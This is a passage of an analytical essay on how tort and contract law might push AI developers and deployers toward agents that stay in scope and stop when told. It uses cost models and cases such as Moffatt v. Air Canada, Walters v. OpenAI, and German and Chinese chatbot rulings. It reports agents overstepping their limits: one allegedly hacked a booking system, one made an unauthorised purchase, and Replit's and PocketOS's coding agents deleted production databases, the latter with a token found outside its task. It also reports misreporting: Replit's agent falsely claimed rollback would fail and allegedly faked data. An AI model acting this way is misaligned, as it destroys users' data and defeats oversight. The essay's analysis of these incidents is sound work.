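# Legal liability for what AI agents do, and whether it makes companies build agents that stay in scope and stop when told

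## How the threat of a lawsuit can change an agent's design

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, buying goods or sending messages, with little human direction. When those actions hurt someone, liability law determines who pays. Most of that law is tort law, which lets people who are harmed sue whoever is responsible and collect money, called damages. Judges and legislators developed tort law to deal with harm from things like carts, factories, drugs and cars, and courts have so far applied it to AI agents in only a handful of cases.

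Damages compensate victims, and the prospect of paying them gives a company a reason to prevent accidents. For companies that build agents, this is mainly a reason to provide two features, scope adherence and interruptibility. An agent adheres to its scope if it keeps to the tasks, systems, data and spending that someone has authorised, and asks before it goes further. It is interruptible if it stops promptly and safely when an authorised person tells it to. Both features cost money to build and can make a product slower or more annoying to use. Whether the threat of a lawsuit outweighs these drawbacks depends on who would have to pay, how much, how soon and how likely that is.

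Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a man in Australia who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class. The company that built the agent is its developer, and the man who put it to work is its deployer, a role businesses often fill. The agent's scope presumably covered finding and reserving a free place, but breaking into the system was well outside it. A confirmation step, which requires a person's approval before the agent acts, might have shown the man the plan before anyone lost a place. A working stop control would have let him halt the agent if he had been watching. The person who lost the place and the business whose system the agent entered could both sue. Possible defendants include the user, the developer and any firm in between that customised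 or hosted the agent.

### The rules that decide who pays

Under negligence law, a party must pay for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand proposed the best-known test of how much care is reasonable in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Under his test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). For an agent, B might be the burden of a confirmation step, including the time people spend approving actions, and P × L the expected losses that the step would prevent. Courts seldom have these numbers, and few juries do the calculation. A plaintiff usually also has to show that the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person would have expected harm of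 that kind. Published accounts of agents exceeding their scope make this easier to show in later cases.

Strict liability makes a party pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) describes negligence as the dominant rule, with strict liability kept mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Under negligence, plaintiffs would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks negligence can still push companies toward stronger controls, much as it has in computer security.

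Product liability falls on the maker or seller of a defective product. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a cracked wheel on one car out of thousands. A design defect is a danger in the design itself, usually one that a feasible alternative would have reduced. An agent that can spend money without a confirmation step might qualify. Failure to warn covers missing or inadequate instructions, such as not telling users that an agent can use any payment card saved in an account. The type of defect matters because much of the United States applies truly strict liability only to manufacturing defects and judges designs and warnings by tests close to negligence. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that agents call for refinements to tort law rather than a new regime, and would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. But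 plaintiffs must first show that an agent is a product, and Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, notes that American jurisdictions have typically classed standalone software as a service, which keeps it outside product liability.

Vicarious liability makes one party legally responsible for another's wrong. For example, an employer pays for an employee's careless driving on a delivery round even if the employer did nothing careless. The doctrine applies to AI agents only by analogy, because an agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong of its own. A tribunal can still reach a similar result on other grounds, as one did in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024) when it held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer. Employers traditionally escape liability when the employee was on a private errand, and a deployer could try the same defence for an agent that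 strayed from its task.

### What a company expects to pay

These rules settle what a company owes once a case reaches judgment. When a company chooses a design, it considers what it expects to pay, which is less because some cases never get that far. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares lawsuits after an accident with safety rules before it, and names four considerations for choosing between them. The first is knowledge. Liability is attractive if companies understand their own risks better than a regulator does, because it leaves the precautions to them. The second is administrative cost. The other two are the chance that an injurer is never sued and the chance that it cannot pay in full, both of which weaken liability. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), models the two tools together.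 In the model, regulation falls short because the regulator lacks knowledge, and liability falls short because some injurers escape suit or have too little money to pay, so there is a case for using both.

The elements fit into one line:

**private exposure = q × min(L, A) ÷ (1 + r)^t**

Here q is the enforcement probability, the chance that somebody detects the harm, traces it, sues and gets paid. L is the loss, A is the value of the assets a court can reach, and min(L, A) is the smaller of the two. The last term discounts for delay, because a company that will owe money in t years can earn a return of r a year on it until then.

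For agents, q is probably the weakest element. In February 2025 Operator, an experimental agent from OpenAI, spent $31.43 on eggs for the Washington Post reporter Geoffrey Fowler, who had not authorised any purchase. Haykel notes that OpenAI had built safeguards meant to stop this kind of irreversible action without permission. Fowler could complain in his newspaper column, but an ordinary customer would have had a claim worth less than an hour of a lawyer's time. Shavell's 2005 survey gives an example of how the cost of suing can remove the incentive to take precautions. A victim loses 100 but would have to spend 200 to sue, so does not sue. The injurer therefore has no reason to take a precaution costing 1, even though it would cut the chance of the accident from certainty to one in a hundred, and society loses 100. If victims did sue, the injurer would take the precaution and the expected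 total cost, including lawyers, would be 4. But a victim deciding whether to sue has no reason to count that benefit. The survey also cites estimates that the American liability system costs a dollar or more to administer for every dollar that victims receive.

Agents that book, buy and delete mostly cause pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury to a person or damage to property. Tort law often does not compensate this kind of loss. A customer may be able to sue under a contract instead, but a stranger, like the person bumped from the fitness class, has no contract with the developer or the user.

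Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts don't always need to see inside an AI system to find fault, and that a court may infer fault from the mere fact that a self-driving car ran a red light. A court could draw a similar inference when an agent cancels a stranger's booking, provided the stranger learns that an agent did it.

The formula leaves out other reasons companies have to be careful, such as the risk of losing customers. In April 2025 a support chatbot at Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device, and many customers cancelled. Haykel reports that the company apologised and issued refunds. Customers can punish a company this way without a lawyer, but people who are not customers have no subscription to cancel, so their protection depends far more on the courts.

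### An invented booking agent

The following numbers are invented. A travel company deploys a booking agent that does 100,000 tasks a year. The agent leaves its scope 50 times a year, for example by cancelling a reservation nobody asked it to touch, and each time somebody outside the company loses $4,000. The harm totals $200,000 a year. A confirmation step would cost $120,000 a year and prevent 45 of the 50 incidents.

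The step is worth taking for society because it prevents $180,000 of harm for $120,000, a net gain of $60,000. It passes the Hand test by the same margin. But the deployer compares the $120,000 with its own expected payments. In the table, q is again the enforcement probability, and the deployer is assumed to have enough assets to pay every claim.

| | Yearly cost without the step | Yearly cost with the step | Step pays if q exceeds | Same, with a three-year delay at 10% |
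|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $200,000 | $140,000 | always pays | always pays |
| Deployer under strict liability | $200,000 × q | $120,000 + $20,000 × q | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Deployer under negligence | $200,000 × q | $120,000 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Under strict liability, the deployer still pays for the five incidents that the confirmation step doesn't prevent. The step therefore saves it $180,000 × q, which exceeds the step's $120,000 cost only if q is above two-thirds. Under negligence, a deployer that uses the step has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for those five incidents. The step then saves it the full $200,000 × q, so q only has to reach 0.60. This assumes that a court would hold a careless deployer liable for all 50 incidents. If the deployer could prove that five of them would have happened even with the step, it would owe nothing for those five whether or not it used the step,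 and the threshold would return to two-thirds.

Delay raises the enforcement probability needed to make the step worthwhile. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar due in three years is worth about 75 cents today, so the step saves the deployer money only if that probability is at least 0.89 under strict liability or 0.80 under negligence. Interest on the award would offset some of this increase. Even without any delay, two out of three injured people would have to sue and collect under strict liability, which is a lot to expect for losses of $4,000.

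The lower threshold is an advantage of negligence, but Shavell identifies a drawback. A deployer that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so that harm gives it no reason to use the agent less. In the example, the step costs $1.20 per task and the remaining harm comes to 20 cents. Under negligence, the deployer will run any task that earns it more than $1.20, although the task costs society $1.40. Strict liability with full enforcement would make it pay the other 20 cents. The difference is trivial for an agent doing 100,000 simple bookings. It grows with the harm that remains after reasonable care, and for an agent with access to a hospital's records or a bank's payment system, it could be the larger part of the problem.

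Dividing damages between companies weakens the incentive further. Suppose that every victim sues and wins, and that a court splits each payment equally between the deployer and the developer. Under strict liability, the confirmation step then saves the deployer only $90,000, so the deployer will not spend $120,000 on it. The two companies together would still gain from the step, so a contract to share its cost could make it worthwhile for the deployer. Such a contract is harder to write when a model maker, a cloud host, a customising firm and a user are all involved.

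In the same calculation, a stop control reduces the average loss when an agent strays, but not how often it strays. If prompt stopping cut that loss from $4,000 to $1,000, it would prevent $150,000 of harm a year, and a deployer under strict liability would pay up to $150,000 × q a year for it. That cost has to include having someone watch the agent, because a stop control prevents no harm if nobody is there to use it.

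### Multiplied damages and empty pockets

Punitive damages are payments on top of compensation. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that, for the purpose of deterrence, courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, an injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Total damages should equal the harm divided by the probability that the injurer is held liable. If injurers escape three times out of four, for example, courts could in principle charge four times the harm in the case they do catch.

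If q = 0.25 for the booking agent, the deployer expects to pay $50,000 a year without a multiplier and skips the step. With a multiplier of four, each successful claim costs $16,000, the expected annual cost returns to $200,000, and the deployer takes the step under either rule. The three-year delay reduces that cost to about $150,000 in today's money, which is still enough to make the deployer take the step. A multiplier of about 5.3 would fully offset the delay. Proposals to apply multiplied damages to AI rest on the same reasoning.

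The reciprocal rule is simple to calculate but harder to apply. Hylton and Miceli (2004), in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?*, trace it back to Bentham and call it one of the basic lessons of law and economics, but dispute its simple form. In the example, more people will sue for $16,000 than for $4,000, so the multiplier raises the low probability of enforcement it was meant to offset, and a court that still multiplies by four will award too much. American courts also reserve punitive damages mostly for outrageous conduct, however likely the defendant was to escape liability. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation, but an enforcement probability of 5% would require a multiplier of 20.

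There is also little sign that punitive damages, as American courts have awarded them, deter accidents. Kip Viscusi's *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998) compared states with and without such awards on accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries and other measures, and found no significant deterrent effect. Viscusi argued that the awards also do economic harm because they penalize companies at random. Courts seldom follow the formula when setting awards, so the study doesn't show what a multiplier tied to the chance of escaping liability would do. But it is a reason to doubt that existing punitive damages already make up for that chance.

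Multiplying damages helps when some injurers escape suit, but not when the injurer cannot pay. A company that cannot pay $1 million will not pay $4 million. Economists had tended to treat these as versions of one problem, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose keeping them apart.

A defendant is judgment-proof if it has too few assets, or too little insurance, to pay for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) begins with an injurer who owns $30,000 and faces liability of $100,000. That injurer will treat the accident as if it cost only $30,000. As a result, it takes too little care and may take up activities it should have avoided. For example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

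In Shavell's model, negligence can also lead a deployer with limited assets to take precautions when strict liability would not. In the booking agent example, suppose that every victim sues and wins at once, and that the courts can reach $130,000 of the deployer's assets, not counting the cost of the step, which it can meet from its running budget. If the deployer skips the step, it loses the $130,000. Under negligence, it spends $120,000 on the step and owes nothing more, so it takes the step. Under strict liability, it would also owe $20,000 for the five remaining incidents, for a total of $140,000, so it does better to skip the step and go bankrupt. With less than $120,000 in assets, the deployer skips the step under both rules.

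A start-up that rents a powerful model and sells an agent built on it can easily be in this position. Shavell reviews several remedies: minimum assets, direct safety regulation, criminal penalties, and compulsory liability insurance, which improves care only if insurers can observe it. Another is to extend liability to a party with more assets, through vicarious liability or by making shareholders pay. Shavell says this reduces risk to the degree that the richer party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A large developer often has the assets, but its control varies, since it can shape how its model behaves but may have no say over which passwords a deployer gives the model.

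### Training the agent or fencing it in

The confirmation step in the example could take either of two forms. The developer can train the model to ask before leaving its scope and to stop when told to. Or the deployer can leave the model as it is and put permission checks around it, so that the agent's login cannot alter other people's bookings, a separate program holds every cancellation until a person approves it, and an operator can cut off the agent's access. The sums so far would be the same for both, because either way fewer people lose $4,000 and fewer sue.

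Liability encourages companies to use whichever safeguard is cheaper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a permission check costs each deployer $120,000 a year and prevents 45 incidents out of 50, and that training the model to ask first would prevent as many but cost its developer $3 million a year. If 100 deployers of the same size share the cost of training, each pays $30,000, which is less than the check costs, but if only ten share it, each pays $300,000, which is more. Even when training is cheaper, the deployer whom a customer sues usually cannot retrain the model. It can add checks, switch to a better-behaved model or bargain with the developer. Unless victims can sue the developer too, liability pushes it to train for deference only indirectly, through pressure from deployers.

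The choice between training an agent to defer and restricting it with permission checks also affects people who will never appear in court. Trained deference stays with the model, even when a deployer installs no checks. A permission check protects only the systems it surrounds, and an agent that does not defer may find a way around it, as the Australian agent allegedly did with the booking system. However badly an agent's training went, though, it cannot delete a database without the password. A careful company would want both protections. But once a permission check has cut expected liability payments to $20,000 a year, adding deference can reduce them by at most that amount.

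Negligence also favors checks because, as Shavell points out, courts cannot include in the standard of care anything they cannot observe, such as how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. A confirmation step leaves a log, and an expert witness can say whether it was switched on. It is much harder to establish afterward how much effort a developer should have spent teaching a model to defer, and whether the model learned to. A company worried about a negligence suit will therefore spend first on precautions it can show a judge. Strict liability does not create this preference, because the company pays for every stray action whatever precautions it took, and so gains from any method that prevents one.

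## Moffatt v. Air Canada: a chatbot's wrong answer

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal over its chatbot's wrong answer. Air Canada gave no evidence that it had taken any precaution, and it lost. The chatbot only answered questions, so it was not an agent, but the ruling is an early and much-cited decision on whether a company must pay for what its software tells a customer. The facts below come from the ruling.

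Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, where Air Canada stated that it did not accept requests after travel.

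Moffatt bought a ticket that day for $794.98 (sums in this case are in Canadian dollars) and a return ticket five days later for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the refund on November 17 and was still emailing the airline the following February. That month, a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon but no refund.

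The airline argued to the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity wording is Rivers's paraphrase, though Schneier, in *AI and Liability*, quotes it as the airline's own argument. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

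### The five things Moffatt had to prove

Moffatt had no lawyer and never named a legal claim. Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to prove a duty of care, a false or misleading statement made without reasonable care, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss.

The first two were easy to establish. Air Canada was selling a service to a consumer, so it had a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate. The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy page.

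On negligence, Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had argued that the correct rule was on a page the chatbot linked to. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Both points bear more on whether Moffatt could trust the answer than on how carefully the airline had built and tested the chatbot. Rivers did not describe what adequate care would have involved.

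Moffatt's reliance was reasonable because a customer had no way to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. As for loss, Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. Moffatt had asked about the discount before travelling and persistently sought the refund afterward, which was consistent with that account.

The damages in effect made Air Canada honour the refund policy that its chatbot had made up. Rivers calculated that the two flights would have cost $979.48 at a bereavement fare of $380 each plus taxes and charges. Air Canada was best placed to prove the real bereavement fare but offered no evidence of it, so Rivers inferred that $380 was right. Subtracting $979.48 from a total price of $1,630.36 gave damages of $650.88. (The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, so the award seems to be $10 short.) With $36.14 in interest and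 $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02 within 14 days.

### A small tribunal and a thin defence

The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, and its rulings do not bind any court. The airline also defended the case poorly. It relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but never gave the tribunal the text, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence.

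Barry Sookman, who wrote a Canadian treatise on computer law, points out that Air Canada could have explained how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent. The airline also does not seem to have relied on any website terms disclaiming liability. A company that did either might win on similar facts. Sookman also mentions a report that the chatbot was not built with AI. If so, the case belongs to an older line of rulings on ordinary software, such as State Farm v. Bockhorst (1972), in which an American appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal issued by its computer.

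### Walters v. OpenAI

OpenAI gave a court the kind of evidence that Air Canada had not provided. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) summarises the case, which began when a journalist, Frederick Riehl, used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit by a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT accurately summarised the parts of the complaint that Riehl pasted in. He then gave it a link to the document. It replied that it could not open links, but after repeated requests it produced a summary anyway, in which the foundation's treasurer was accused of embezzlement and identified as Mark Walters, a radio host. The lawsuit contained no such accusation, as Riehl worked out within an hour and a half. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial.

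The court gave three grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not read the document, OpenAI's terms of use included a warning about errors, and Riehl did not believe the output. Second, Walters had not shown negligence. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done in OpenAI's place, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Walters argued that releasing a model known to produce false statements was negligent. The judge answered that this would be strict liability, because no amount of care would then protect a developer. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or likely to be false, but he could not. Third, Walters admitted he had suffered no loss.

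Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the suit so weak that it offers only limited lessons. He does point out that judging negligence by industry practice has an awkward result, because OpenAI largely sets that practice and so will probably always meet the standard, while smaller companies may not.

Air Canada and Walters both lost on negligence after leaving the other side's case largely unanswered. But Moffatt believed the chatbot and spent money because of it, while Riehl did not believe the output and Walters suffered no loss. OpenAI's warnings to Riehl defeated a claim by Walters, who was not part of the conversation, because defamation depends on how the reader understands a statement. Walters argued that the warnings showed OpenAI knew its output was unreliable, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*.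 The judge counted them as evidence of care. Walters's argument could do better in a case with a real loss, since a company that warns of a danger can hardly call it unforeseeable.

### Whether a warning is enough

A company can write a disclaimer in one line, but keeping a chatbot accurate takes testing before launch and again whenever a policy changes. If courts accept the disclaimer as a defense, companies have little legal reason to pay for the testing. Rulings in 2026 were split on whether such disclaimers protect companies.

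The Hangzhou Internet Court in China accepted warnings as part of a defence. A user had asked an AI app about a university, and the app gave a false campus address. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. City News Service reports that he sued for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. It held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise of its own and, according to Sixth Tone, that the developer had not authorised this one to make promises on its behalf. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG explains that Chinese courts class generative AI as a service, so a developer is liable only if it was at fault. Developers have won so far by showing both clear, repeated warnings and technical safeguards, such as having the model look up documents before it answers, so a warning alone might not have been enough here.

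Two German courts were less receptive. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company run by two doctors known from the media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, after its chatbot answered in April 2025 that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had completed the training. Aesthetify said that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own, accurate web pages. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that people know such systems make mistakes.

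The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of this in May 2026. After the association complained, Aesthetify had switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally about specialist titles and a filter to block the German word for a specialist doctor. The judges took the ease of this repair as proof that the company controlled the chatbot and could have done the same before launch. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove negligence, so this reasoning may not succeed there. The judges also found no basis for assuming that customers distrust chatbots. They wrote that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed the chatbot if it had expected customers to disbelieve it.

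Aesthetify had to pay the costs of the case and €260 toward the cost of the association's warning letter. The court also issued an injunction ordering it to stop making the false claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. Aesthetify had fixed the chatbot a year earlier but had refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat the claims. The ruling was not final in June 2026, and an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice was permitted, according to a case note by the law firm CMS (*Germany*, 2026).

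Later in May, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), issued an interim injunction against Google. The written summaries above Google's search results, called AI Overviews, had wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams run by unrelated firms. German courts had generally required search engines to act only after someone reported an obvious violation. The Munich judges held that an overview is Google's own statement rather than a list of other people's statements. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers this step far more unusual than the falsehood itself. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it, and that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check them. Google said it would appeal, according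 to Security Management.

These courts applied different laws, so their rulings do not directly contradict each other. Warnings helped developers of general-purpose assistants whose users had specific reasons for doubt. Companies fared worse when the software answered questions about their own business, or when they published its output as a finished summary. The rulings leave open whether a clear warning would protect these companies, because Air Canada relied on no disclaimer and the Munich judges noted that the overview itself contained no hint that it might be unreliable. An airline that placed a clear warning and the fare rules beside every answer would have a better defence than Air Canada had, but Rivers's question about why customers should have to double-check suggests it might still lose.

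DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) interprets Moffatt and the Hamm ruling as signs that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites. The firm, whose lawyers helped defend OpenAI against Walters, knew of no similar American decision by June 2026. California, however, has barred defendants from arguing that an AI autonomously caused the harm. Strict liability describes Hamm better than Moffatt. The German court treated the false answers as the company's own breach, whether or not it had been careful. Rivers applied a negligence test, and Air Canada offered no evidence that it had taken care.

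However much disclaimers help with chatbots, they should help less with agents. A warning works by prompting someone to check an answer before relying on it, but a person whose reservation was cancelled by an agent had nothing to check.

### Contracts made by software

American law gives customers who make some mistaken purchases a right that no disclaimer can remove. The right comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted, according to Proskauer.

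Under section 14 of the Act, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did, and so can a program and a person. The drafters explain in their comments that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Under section 9, an order placed by someone's software counts as that person's order. Schneier similarly recommends that the law treat AI as an agent of whoever deploys it, so that a company is bound by its AI's contracts as it would be by an employee's. The drafters' example, however, was a computer that reorders stock within set limits. Their reasoning fits less well when an AI agent buys something its user never asked for, since nobody programmed or instructed it to make that purchase.

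Section 10 deals with mistakes. Suppose a customer ordering from a shop's bot types 1,000 boxes instead of 100. She can cancel the order if the bot gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must promptly tell the shop that she made a mistake and did not mean to be bound, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the boxes, and not have used or benefited from them. If the bot had shown her the order and asked her to approve it, she would instead have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which usually favours a seller that had no reason to notice the error.

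A confirmation step therefore moves the risk of the customer's typing error from the shop to the customer. The drafters intended this incentive, and their comments suggest a confirmation screen or a message the customer must accept before the sale is complete. Section 10 also bars the parties from changing this rule by agreement, so a shop that wants to avoid cancelled orders has to build the step rather than rely on its terms of service. A customer starts by sending a notice rather than suing, although she may still have to fight for a refund if the shop has already charged her card.

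Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) advises companies that offer purchasing agents to let customers review and correct each transaction. A customer who could have corrected an error and didn't has arguably accepted the purchase. The advice is sound, but the drafters' comments limit the right to cancel to errors made by a human being who is dealing with somebody else's software. When OpenAI's Operator bought eggs that Geoffrey Fowler had not authorised, the software made the error, and it was acting for him, not for the grocer. On those facts he would have to rely on the law of mistake or a claim against OpenAI.

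Another part of section 10 does cover machine errors, but only if the two parties had agreed on a procedure for catching them. For example, a grocer might agree to text a customer before filling any order over $30. If it skipped the text and delivered $31.43 worth of eggs that the customer's agent had ordered by mistake, the customer could probably cancel. Few shoppers have such an agreement with a shop. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, companies that offer purchasing agents manage the risk of errors with contract terms, features that prevent errors, and logs of the agent's actions.

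### Small awards and larger fines

| Ruling | Defendant | Outcome for the defendant | Time from the answer to the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | Airline using the chatbot | Pays CA$812.02 | 15 months |
| Walters | Developer | Pays nothing | About 2 years |
| Hangzhou | Developer | Pays nothing | 7 months |
| Hamm | Company using the chatbot | Pays €260 and costs; injunction | 13 months |
| Munich | Google, for its own summaries | Pays most of the costs; injunction | 4 months |

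Moffatt's claim was unusually easy to enforce. The defendant's name was on the website, a screenshot proved what the chatbot had written, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Moffatt risked $125 in fees, which the airline had to repay, to recover $650, so Shavell's example of a victim who must spend 200 to recover a loss of 100 hardly applies. Even so, the claim took 15 months and considerable persistence, and many customers would have taken the coupon instead.

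The award was trivial for an airline. A hundred such defeats would cost about $81,000, and nobody outside Air Canada knows how many customers received the same answer. An airline has cheaper options than making its chatbot reliable on every subject. It can pay the few customers who complain, or it can stop the chatbot from describing refund rules and have it link to the policy page. Aesthetify's filter on a single word is a fix of the second kind. Marian Klingebiel of the firm UNVERZAGT Law recommends similar measures in Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), including topic filters, spot checks and handing difficult questions to a person. These measures limit what a chatbot may promise, much as a spending limit restricts what an agent may buy, but they don't change the underlying model.

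The German injunctions create a different and stronger incentive. A fine of up to €250,000 for each breach gives a company good reason to be able to suppress a particular output quickly once someone objects. Aesthetify could do this immediately. Google received the publisher's complaint on February 2, 2026, but according to the publisher, a search eight days later still produced a similar summary. Shutting off one false statement is different from halting an agent in the middle of a task, but both require someone watching for complaints and a control that works.

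Little of this pressure falls on the companies that train the models. OpenAI and the Chinese developer paid nothing, and Google lost because it had published the summaries under its own name. Moffatt and the Hamm ruling held businesses liable for the chatbots they had added to their websites. Such businesses usually cannot retrain the chatbot.

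## Replit and PocketOS: coding agents that deleted live databases

A coding agent runs commands itself, often on systems that a business depends on to operate. One such agent deleted its user's live database in July 2025, and another did the same in April 2026. Both users got their data back. In both cases a supplier changed its product within days, long before any court could have ordered it to pay.

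### The code freeze at Replit

Replit sells a service whose agent builds software from requests in plain language. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried it in a 12-day experiment in July 2025. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. He had also told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). SFist (2025) reports a further order to show him every proposed change first. The agent deleted the production database anyway. (Production means the live version that a business relies on, as opposed to a test copy.)

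The agent then wrongly reported that a rollback to an earlier version would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025), but a user who trusted the agent might have given up on the data. NDTV reports that Lemkin also alleged the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports.

On July 20, two days after Lemkin complained on X, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and a review of the incident. Over the weekend, Replit's staff had begun separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on a test copy cannot touch live data. They also improved rollbacks and worked on a planning-only mode, which lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Tom's Hardware expected the code freeze to hold from then on.

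### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. On April 24, 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), it was using Cursor, a coding tool that Anysphere has since renamed Grok Build, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

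The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. It needed a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. Railway's programming interface (API) did not require confirmation, and the agent deleted the volume with one command in nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold the production data.

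Two of the agent's standing instructions told it never to guess and never to run destructive "git" commands unless the user asked. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so a lawyer for Anysphere could argue that the agent broke the spirit of the second rule but not its letter. Crane asked the agent to explain itself and published its list of broken rules as a confession. The list is weaker evidence than a confession or the log of commands, because a language model asked for its reasons writes a plausible account instead of reading them from a record.

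The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, renters arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

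Railway recovered the data within days. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway extended the 48 hours to the API and delayed the deletion of backups too. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work needed.

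### Who could have sued whom

Lemkin dealt with one company, which supplied both the agent and the database, so his claim would have been against Replit.

A renter whose booking was missing could complain to the rental firm, and the firm could claim against PocketOS, which had sold it the software and used the agent. PocketOS could then claim against Anysphere, because the agent strayed from its task, and against Railway, because its API wiped a live volume on a single request. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. PocketOS apparently used Claude only through Cursor. If so, it had no contract with Anthropic and would have had to sue it in tort.

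The defendants would have blamed one another, and blamed PocketOS for keeping a powerful token in a file. Most American states reduce a claimant's damages by the claimant's share of the fault. It is a separate question whether an agent's departure from its instructions shows that anyone was careless.

### What the contracts leave

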